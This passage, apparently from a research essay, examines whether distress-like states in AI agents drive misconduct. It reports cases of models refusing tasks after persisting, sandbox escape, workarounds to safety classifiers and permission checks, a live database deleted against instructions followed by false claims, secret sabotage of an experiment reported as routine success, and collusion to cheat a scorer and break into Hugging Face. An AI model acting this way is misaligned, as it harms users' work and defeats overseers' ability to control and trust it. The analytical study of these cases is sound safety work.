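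Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their task-badness signal when Qwen edited tests it could not pass. The second spike in the algebra transcript suggests that the desperation reading tracked the model's expectation of success. If so, the reading may have reflected how the work seemed to be going without pushing the model toward the trick.

A monitor that checked only the end of the run would have found a satisfied model submitting its work. The useful warning came earlier, when the model had already identified the problem as underspecified and could have reported it.

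Agents sometimes misbehave after meeting an obstacle without any report of distress. In a later system card, Anthropic described rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent could do this out of desperation, or because it judged the check to be a software fault.

### Trying 847 times

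In another transcript, Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question, but the tool it used to run commands returned nothing. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed silently. The "desperate" reading rose more slowly over 847 attempts. The model tried writing its output as the names of files, opening network ports and passing information through the system that looks up internet addresses. One of its code comments was "# This is getting desperate".

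The "sorry" reading rose toward the end, as the model kept rewriting an apology for being unable to answer. It could have made up an answer at any point in those 847 attempts but didn't, so a high desperation reading does not guarantee dishonesty. But the state didn't restrain the model either, since a sensible agent would have reported the broken tool after the first dozen commands.

The model's persistence also carried some risk. An intruder might hide output in file names and address lookups in the same way to get information out of a restricted system. Nobody seems to have been harmed here, where the model was only trying to read its own results, but the same workarounds could break a rule in an environment that blocked output on purpose. An agent's ideas usually become less conventional as it makes more attempts, and it may eventually try methods that nobody thought to forbid.

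The order of the two readings may also help explain why steering an early version of this model toward frustration reduced destructive actions in Anthropic's tests. Frustration peaked while the model was still trying ordinary commands, and desperation grew as its methods became stranger. Perhaps frustration belongs to an early stage of failure, when asking for help is still an obvious option, and desperation to a later one. However, this is only one transcript, and Anthropic chose it because it was striking.

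### Giving up

During training, Mythos Preview sometimes produced a different word from the one intended. It tried to correct the mistake but produced the wrong word again, and its text showed varying amounts of anger and distress. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and estimates that it affected about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had earlier attributed thrashing to training examples with incorrect answers, but it also happened with things like variable names in code, which suggests that the cause is memorised sequences of text more generally.

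The model usually recovered, but occasionally it stopped trying to overcome the wrong answer and returned an empty one, such as an empty list. That looks like the withdrawal the braking view predicts, but quitting protects people only if they can tell that the agent has quit. If a hospital used the software to list patients allergic to a drug and got back an empty list, staff could reasonably conclude that there were none.

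Averaged over 40 episodes, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when it recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern. The first error therefore seems to have triggered the state, rather than the state causing the error. Researchers could examine whether the state then contributed to the model giving up by comparing the readings in episodes that ended in recovery with those in episodes that ended in an empty answer.

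Some quitting was more deliberate. Several users inside Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had abandoned a task, saying that it was too difficult and that it did not want to continue, and had kept refusing over several more exchanges. The reports were frequent enough that Anthropic suspected these were not isolated incidents, but the monitors that rated emotional tone had missed the behavior.

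This is the best real-world evidence here that agents sometimes withdraw from hard work instead of cheating. It is weaker evidence that distress makes them withdraw, because the monitors detected no distress in what the model wrote. A quiet refusal could reflect resignation or a judgement that the task was not worth attempting.

In long interviews, Mythos Preview consistently said that one of its main concerns was having no tool for ending conversations in Claude Code. This wish does not look very strong in forced choices. On average, five models preferred being able to end interactions to being slightly helpful to a user only 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any welfare measure they were offered.

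### Destroying work

Google's Gemini models became known in 2025 for long passages of self-reproach. *Gemma Needs Help* quotes Gemini 2.5 Pro telling a user, "I have wasted your time with incorrect and frankly embarrassing mistakes". In one widely shared case, a user's coding agent repeatedly called itself a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Gemini at Google, publicly called the behaviour an infinite looping bug. That explanation is compatible with a distress-like state, since Gemma also became more distressed when it could see its own earlier replies.

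*Gemma Needs Help* also mentions a case where Gemini deleted an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. This resembles the "self-deletion" that Shah and Africa observed in Gemma, except that Gemini deleted real files. The agent stopped working on the problem, as the braking view predicts, but it destroyed the user's work in the process.

The case people most often describe as an AI panicking involved an agent from Replit, a company that offers tools for writing software. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent when it deleted a live database, despite an instruction to make no further changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate live databases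 from those used in development.

The agent's statement "I panicked" is poor evidence that it did. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to an accusing question, with the record of its actions in front of it. People who have broken something in a hurry often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could easily say the same. In Ferrara's experiments, models also almost never named a state that researchers had put into their activations unless it had already shown up in their text. The agent's false statement about restoring the data is another reason to distrust its account of itself.

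In Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive commands than before harmless pauses. If Replit's agent worked in a similar way, it may have been confident when it deleted the database and started to sound distressed only after someone complained. No published readings from that agent show whether this happened.

### Calling for help

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs tested whether language models could run a simulated vending-machine business for months. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Some runs went badly, although the test wasn't meant to cause distress.

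In one run of a simulated vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. When it could not restock the machine, it decided to close the business, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Told to continue, it refused, saying the business no longer existed. In other runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extravagant legal threats, and Gemini 2.0 Flash described itself in the third person as listless and defeated.

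The letter to the FBI was, in a sense, an escalation to a human, but it was useless because the agent had misunderstood its situation and the fee was a normal part of the simulation. Distress, if that is the right word, may make an agent more likely to raise an alarm without making the alarm more accurate. The agent also wrote to the wrong people, and it could have solved the original problem by checking its storage again.

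A designed experiment offers a useful contrast. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave agents increasingly severe challenges and examined both their internal assessments and the action plans they showed to others. As the challenges accumulated, the agents moved from their own fallback plans to plans that depended on humans. They also admitted the limits of their abilities more often:

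| Text examined | Light challenge | Heavy challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assessments | 2 of 120 | 62 of 120 |
| Action plans | 8 of 120 | 34 of 120 |

Only 7 of 720 texts expressed strain, and none of these was an action plan, but the agents reported rising workload and negative emotion when answering structured questions. Agents can therefore ask people for help as work gets harder without sounding upset. Under heavy challenge, they admitted limits nearly twice as often in their assessments as in their plans, so someone who read only the plans would have underestimated how much trouble they were in. The experiment increased difficulty and negative emotion together, so it cannot show whether the emotion contributed to the requests for help.

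### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a very hard set of cybersecurity problems, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite this case as a possible result of accumulated failure, and the start of the episode fits that idea well. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the first entry on the message board the agents used came from an agent asking for help with an impossible task.

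OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the unsanctioned board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, the agents found a method that worked on every problem, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, and 700 agents joined it.

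The investigators thought the main apparent motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. This knowledge would help the agents get their cheats accepted, so calling the motive "curiosity" would be slightly misleading. An agent under pressure could have the same aim, although stealing the answers would be the more obvious one for an agent desperate to pass.

The timing is somewhat stronger evidence against despair as the whole explanation. By the time of the attack, the agents already had a general way to cheat and were working together to improve it. That looks more like an organised research project than a last resort after days of failure. Repeated failure may have started the cheating, while the shared project sustained and expanded it.

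It would also be a mistake to count 700 participants as 700 separate cases of an agent cracking under pressure. They read the same board and built on each other's work. Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their decisions. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about ten. If the agents shared the same underlying model, the true correlation could easily be higher. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part, so the situation did not force every agent to join. It is unclear from the available accounts whether that agent had failed less often than the others or was in a different state.

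The first message suggests that asking for help is not always a safe response to failure. The agent asked other agents that had the same problem and the same incentive to cheat, whereas a person running the test could have told it to stop.

### How cases reach the public

People share transcripts that are funny or alarming, so one in which an agent deletes a database and says it panicked is much more likely to spread than one in which an agent complains and then finishes the job. This selection can make distress and misconduct appear strongly linked even if they are not.

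Suppose that distressed and calm agents each do damage in 1% of runs. Half of the runs with both distress and damage become public, but only one in 1,000 of the distressed runs that end harmlessly. The share of publicly known distressed runs that did damage would then be:

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83

Readers would see damage in 83% of distressed runs, even though the true figure is 1% and distress had no effect. Selection can also hide restraint, because users have little reason to post about an agent that becomes discouraged, stops and tells them why.

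To learn whether distress goes with misconduct, one needs the rate among distressed agents and the rate among the others:

relative risk = P(misconduct | distress) / P(misconduct | no distress)

Publicly reported incidents mostly involve distressed agents that misbehaved, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave with or without signs of distress. Companies that monitor both emotional tone and misconduct could compare the two rates using their own logs, provided the runs involve similar tasks and similar numbers of failures. METR's president argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. For this question, the most useful facts would include the many runs in which a struggling agent did nothing wrong.

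Text is also a weak substitute for internal readings. Anthropic compared probe readings from Mythos Preview's answers to 450 questions with another model's ratings of the emotion in the text. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the emotion, so the ratings accounted for only about 3% to 21% of the variation in the readings. The agreement was weakest for calm, so it is especially risky to infer a calm state from a composed transcript. These correlations come from conversation and could be higher or lower in long coding tasks.

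A psychiatrist who spent about 20 hours with an early version of Mythos Preview predicted that it would have distress rooted in a fear of failure and would suppress that distress in order to perform. The psychiatrist's method was designed for people, so the prediction is only a hypothesis for a language model. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Claude Opus 5* that a later model, which had the best results of any recent model on its welfare and alignment tests, may mainly have become the best at taking tests. If either suspicion is right, expressed distress could become rarer in deployment records while the states that affect conduct stay much the same.

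## Whether calmer systems are safer or more effective at doing harm

Two research teams trained Gemma 3 27B to react less badly to failure. This is the model that opened a forbidden answer key more often after repeated rejection. Both teams reduced its distress, and one also reduced its misconduct, but some of the methods made the model worse at noticing mistakes. An agent that stays calm while doing harm might also do it more skilfully and give people less warning.

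### Training Gemma to take rejection calmly

Jhaveri and colleagues built their main training set from Gemma's own outputs. It contained 6,000 correct solutions to school mathematics problems, written in a calm tone, and 1,500 review episodes in which the model finds and fixes a planted error. Training on this set reduced the rise in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.46).

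The calm tone made no significant difference. Neutral narration with the same review episodes shrank the rise by 1.20 points, and calm narration without them shrank it by 1.18. The review episodes did change the model's ability to correct errors. When the researchers corrupted a step in a worked solution, the model trained on calm narration and review repaired it 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, while the model trained on calm narration alone repaired it 2.0 to 3.2 points less often.

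Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Gemma toward a joyful character, which reduced the rise in frustration by 2.11 points. They trained another version on 15,172 documents they wrote about an invented research field in which failed attempts are a normal early part of any long effort, and this also reduced frustration.

A model's own calm replies could help keep it calm, so the researchers gave every version the same conversations, which the original Gemma had written, and then gave each a chance to misbehave. They report how much each kind of training changed misconduct after seven rejections, and how much larger that change was than the change after seven neutral messages. The rates below are calculated from those differences.

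| Training | Change in frustration probe (standard deviations) | Misconduct after rejections | Misconduct after neutral messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 49% |
| Calm narration with review | −0.42 | 46% | 35% |
| Neutral narration with review | −0.31 | 48% | 31% |
| Calm narration, no review | −0.32 | 53% | 35% |
| Joyful character | −0.66 | 36% | 33% |
| Documents reframing failure | −1.07 | 26% | 29% |

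Calm narration with review lowered misconduct after rejections by 18.5 points, but it also lowered misconduct after neutral messages by 14.7. The part specific to rejection is the difference:

−18.5 − (−14.7) = −3.8 points

That is about a fifth of the total, and its confidence interval includes zero. If the training worked by calming the model, most of the benefit should have appeared in the conversations that upset it. The training seems instead to have changed something that affects the model's conduct whether or not anyone has rejected its work.

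It is not clear what that was. Training on thousands of worked solutions may have made Gemma more inclined to do the work itself and less inclined to use tools. Using tools less would look like better conduct in this test, because the type of misconduct that changed most involves opening a file. The misconduct rate also includes quitting, so a model that learned to persist would score better even when stopping was sensible. Calming could still explain some of the general improvement, because Gemma showed some frustration even in the control conversations about impossible puzzles.

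The joyful character and the reframing documents did reduce the effect of rejection. Joyful training removed 12.5 of the roughly 16 points of misconduct that rejection added, and the documents removed 18.7, more than the whole effect. But these were also the two methods that damaged error correction. The joyful model caught planted errors in 24.5% of solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. The model trained on the documents reframing failure repaired corrupted steps 22.7 points less often and flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, up from 10%. It had become worse at telling good work from bad, much as Qwen3.6-27B lost track of failed tests under strong steering.

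Across the five trained models, the fall in misconduct correlated strongly with the fall in the frustration probe's readings (about 0.98) and much less with the frustration visible in the text (about 0.50). This fits the idea that an internal state matters more than tone. But five models are very few, and the two with the lowest probe readings were also the most damaged, so whatever impaired their checking could have lowered both the readings and the misconduct.

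### Removing distress with 280 examples

*Gemma Needs Help* used much less data: 280 frustrated replies to impossible number puzzles, each paired with a calm reply to the same puzzle. Gemma produced the calm replies after being told that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win. The training examples left out these reassurances. Reassurance alone lowered the average distress score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

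They then used direct preference optimisation to make Gemma favour the calm replies. The method minimises:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(f)/π₀(f))])

Here c is the calm reply, f is the frustrated one, π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the original model's probability of giving it. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds to differences from the original model. After one pass through the pairs, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The effect extended to ordinary text questions, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall.

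Showing a model calm text does not reliably make it calm. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies did not reduce distress, and one version slightly increased it. When Jhaveri and colleagues put 32 examples of calm replies to complaints in Gemma's prompt, negative emotion increased.

The loss depends only on the probabilities of pieces of text, so training could reduce it either by changing the state that produces despairing replies or by blocking the words and leaving the state unchanged. A model that learned only to block the words might still act on anger or desperation, while anyone reading its output would see nothing wrong. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* makes this a realistic concern, because in its experiments a probe could read an induced state that the models did not report.

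In Gemma, the evidence favours a change in the model's internal processing, not just its wording. Training only layers 40 onward, near the output, did not reduce distress effectively, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. A measure of emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the trained model processed highly frustrated text. The researchers warn that a more capable model might manage its output more strategically, and that training against emotion in a model's written reasoning could remove a useful warning sign.

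Jhaveri and colleagues' test on identical conversations supports the same conclusion for their method, since both the probe readings and the misconduct fell. The drop in misconduct is the more reliable result, because fine-tuning can move the direction that represents frustration, and a probe built on the original model would then give a lower reading even if the state were just as strong.

After the preference training, the model avoided spiraling into despair but could not reliably recover once it was there. When the researchers started a reply with deeply despairing text, 38% of the trained model's continuations remained highly frustrated. An agent that takes over a long session from another model could face the same situation. The researchers also did not test whether the trained Gemma cheated less, so the effect of this more thorough treatment for visible distress on safety is unknown.

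### How a calmer agent could do more harm

Panic might make an agent more likely to act on a goal its users would not allow, but it might also make the agent clumsy and conspicuous, as strong anger did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. A calm agent with the same goal could choose a better moment, make fewer mistakes and leave fewer traces.

This argument involves three quantities: the chance p that the agent attempts a harmful act during a task, the chance c that it carries the act out successfully, and the chance u that nobody notices in time. If harm costs L₁ when it goes unnoticed and L₂ when someone catches it, the expected harm per task is:

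E = p c [u L₁ + (1 − u) L₂]

The following numbers are invented. Unnoticed harm costs $100,000 and noticed harm costs $10,000.

| Agent | p | c | u | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated | 4% | 30% | 20% | $336 |
| Calm | 2% | 60% | 50% | $660 |
| Agitated, but composed in tone | 4% | 30% | 50% | $660 |

The calm agent attempts harm half as often as the agitated agent, but its expected harm is almost twice as large, so a test that counted only attempts would wrongly rank it as safer. For the two agents' expected harm to be equal, the calm agent would have to attempt harm in only about 1% of tasks.

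The last row assumes that training changes only the model's tone. The agent attempts harm as often and as clumsily as before, but people miss more of it, so the expected harm rises just as much. It therefore matters whether training changes a state or hides it. Steering Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation has already produced something like this, since it sometimes made the model cheat while writing calmly.

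The example only works if a calmer model still attempts some harm. Steering Sonnet 4.5 toward calm cut blackmail to zero, and with no attempts, skill and concealment make no difference. The argument also applies mainly to deliberate harm. If an agent deletes the wrong folder through haste, greater competence should prevent the mistake rather than make it more damaging. Peaceful states increased destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview, apparently because the model deliberated less and became more careless, not because it became more cunning.

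### Whether calm brings competence

Few experiments have measured how emotion affects both safety and skill in the same model. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10 with 0 as neutral. They tested the model on prompts designed to draw out harmful, biased or invented content, and separately as an agent with modules for planning, deciding and acting.

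| Dimension | Setting with a lower safety risk | Reduction from neutral | Setting with the most agent success | Improvement over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 (mildly negative) | 52.7% | −3 (mildly negative) | 16.0% |
| Arousal | −3 (mildly calm) | 21.7% | +3 (mildly alert) | 16.7% |
| Dominance | +6 (strongly in control) | 68.3% | +3 (mildly in control) | 28.0% |

A mildly negative state made the model both safer and more successful, which supports the braking view and shows that safety and competence need not trade off. Lower arousal also made the model safer, but it did not produce the best agent. If the same held for harmful tasks, a calmer agent would be less effective at them, contrary to the example above.

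In the same agent, positive valence made the model revise its plans less often, by 23.2% at the setting with the fewest revisions. Mythos Preview similarly deliberated for less time in peaceful states. Revising less would help an agent if its plan was good but hurt it if the plan was bad.

These results come from one small model, and the agent's tasks involved answering questions and using tools to find information, not hiding anything from a user. Part of the safety benefit of high dominance is also less impressive because the model often gave a generic reply that it could not answer. Steering random components produced much weaker patterns on a logic test, so the emotional content probably matters, but there is little reason to expect the exact settings to work in larger systems.

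### The most settled model and the riskiest

Mythos Preview might seem to confirm the fear that calmer systems are more dangerous. Anthropic judged it "probably the most psychologically settled model" it had trained and its best-aligned on nearly every measure, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model the company had released before.

Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. It often works in ways users find harder to follow, and because it is reliable, they tend to give it more freedom and watch it less.

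Each of these reasons fits the formula for expected harm, and none depends on the model being calm. Greater capability raises c and L₁, while unfamiliar methods and lighter supervision both raise u. Greater use raises the total expected harm, which is N × E for an agent that carries out N tasks.

The incidents that worried Anthropic also seem to have depended on the model's skill and access. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In a rarer kind of case, an early version used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Such concealment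 appeared in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and Anthropic found no clear examples in the final version.

Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate a model's decisions from its abilities. In the formula, p had fallen while the other terms had risen. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

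Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as "settled" also means something different from "peaceful" in the steering experiments. Anthropic based it largely on interviews about 17 aspects of the model's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, along with behavioural tests and emotion probes. Mythos Preview rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of interviews and mildly positive in 33.8%, and it held its views more consistently than older models when an interviewer tried to lead it. These interview results are evidence of stable opinions about its circumstances, but they reveal little about which emotion vectors are active when the model is about to overwrite a file.

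More capable models are not generally more content. *AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's project page for research by Ren and colleagues, reports that larger models had a larger share of negative experiences than smaller models from the same companies. Mythos Preview is a single case, and its capability, autonomy and settledness all increased at once. To isolate the effect of settledness, a developer would need to compare versions of one model that have the same abilities and permissions but differ in how easily they become distressed.

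### Covert sabotage in simulated work

Some of the best recent evidence on concealed misconduct comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents with wide permissions. The fictional team planned an experiment to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Records the agent could read said that it had already objected because it believed the change would stop the model from withdrawing consent. The project leader had overruled the agent and restricted where it could post.

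In the main case study, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that openly cancelling the run would alert the team, who would restart it. It concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It secretly altered the run so that the experiment would have no effect while appearing to succeed, and reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved materials.

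The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Another model judged whether each agent had made an unauthorised change and whether it had told the team.

| Models | Runs | Secret intervention | Disclosed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Five Claude models | 100 | 0 | 39 |
| Six other models | 120 | 1 | 41 |

In the main case, Gemini reasoned methodically and showed no sign of panic. It considered how the team would react, looked for a quieter method and decided what to leave out of its report. This behaviour matches what the argument about calm agents predicts, but nobody measured Gemini's emotional state, and the desperation experiments on Sonnet 4.5 showed that composed prose is not reliable evidence of calm. Being overruled and then restricted might even have produced frustration, if Gemini represents such states.

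The results therefore show that an agent can sabotage work patiently and secretly, but not that calm helped it do so. They also do not establish how common such sabotage is, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenario against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion of a test explains the behaviour.

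The case study also suggests an easy way to reduce u. Gemini left the change out of its report but did not lie when the leader asked specific questions. A team that routinely asks agents to confirm what they used and changed would catch some concealment whatever state the agent was in, although a more determined agent could lie.

### Calibrating states instead of maximising cheerfulness

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that developers should not try to make models as happy as possible, because high happiness brings problems such as sycophancy. They propose calibration, which means keeping the behaviour that varies with a model's state within a harmless range while the model still accurately represents how well it is doing. They also oppose training a model's states away, because the states may help an agent decide when to persist or change approach, and because they help people predict what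 the agent will do.

Research on AI wellbeing illustrates what maximising could do. Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to write "euphorics", passages that a model would prefer to almost anything else. One describes sunlight, fresh bread and the company of friends. In contrived choices, models preferred such a text to saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety presents euphorics as a practical way to make AI systems happier without reducing their abilities. But an agent that valued a pleasant state this highly could be dangerous if it had any means of obtaining one.

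The training rewarded each text for winning hypothetical comparisons, so it may have found wording that exploits a weakness in how the model answers such questions. The finding does not show that the model would sacrifice a person during real work, but it is a good reason not to use a model's stated preferences as a training target.

Calibration can be stated as two conditions. If f is how badly the task is really going and z is the model's distress-like state, then z should rise with f, so that the model notices failure. But the chance of misconduct should stay about the same as z rises:

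P(misconduct | high z) ≈ P(misconduct | low z)

No method tested on Gemma stopped rejection from increasing misconduct while preserving error correction. After calm narration with review, rejection still added about 12 points of misconduct, and the two methods that nearly eliminated that effect damaged error correction. The review episodes are the most promising component because they taught the model to check its work and did not depend on making it cheerful.

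There may be no single harmless range of states, since calm reduced cheating and blackmail in one Claude model while similar states increased destructive actions in another. A state that suits an agent facing an impossible test could be wrong for one about to change a live database. Developers may therefore have to reduce how much a model's state affects its actions instead of looking for one safe state. Jhaveri and colleagues add that other kinds of safety training, such as making a model more averse to risk, could accidentally shift its state, so developers should check for new desperation, anxiety or complacency afterwards.

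### The objection that welfare training makes models hard to control

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, according to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*. The constitution tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain and that Anthropic is working on model welfare. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), argues that a model trained on such ideas will come to act as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that it may be impossible to control a highly capable system with those beliefs.

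Suleyman also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning because it trains Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, then treats that uncertainty as a reason to take its welfare seriously. In an interview described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called the constitution's suggestion that Claude may act as a conscientious objector a "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* argues similarly, from within AI safety, that raising the question in the constitution amounts to telling Claude that it might be selfish and unaligned, which could help make it so.

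Some evidence supports this concern. In the experiment that Xiao and colleagues cite, training a model to assert that it was conscious also changed its preferences about shutdown. In the sabotage simulation, many different models overrode their instructions because they objected to an experiment on grounds close to model welfare.

The same simulation counts against the idea that Claude's constitution is the main cause. The five Claude models intervened openly in 39% of runs and the six other models in 34%, a small gap given how few runs there were. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted in secret most often, and Google has published no comparable constitution for it. Suleyman offers the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a warning, but they came from OpenAI, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse they would have been if they had believed in their own rights.

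Mythos Preview's choices also give limited support to the fear of a self-interested model. It almost always chose a small reduction in harm to others over a benefit to its own welfare. But it was more willing than earlier models to give up a little helpfulness for such a benefit. These were stated choices with low stakes, so they are weak evidence about how it would act in a conflict over something like retraining or shutdown.

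Suleyman objects to teaching a model that it may have interests of its own, but developers can train a model to handle failure well without teaching it that. Jhaveri and colleagues' narration data consisted of mathematics problems and corrected mistakes, with nothing about consciousness or rights, so a developer who fully accepts Suleyman's objection could still use that data.
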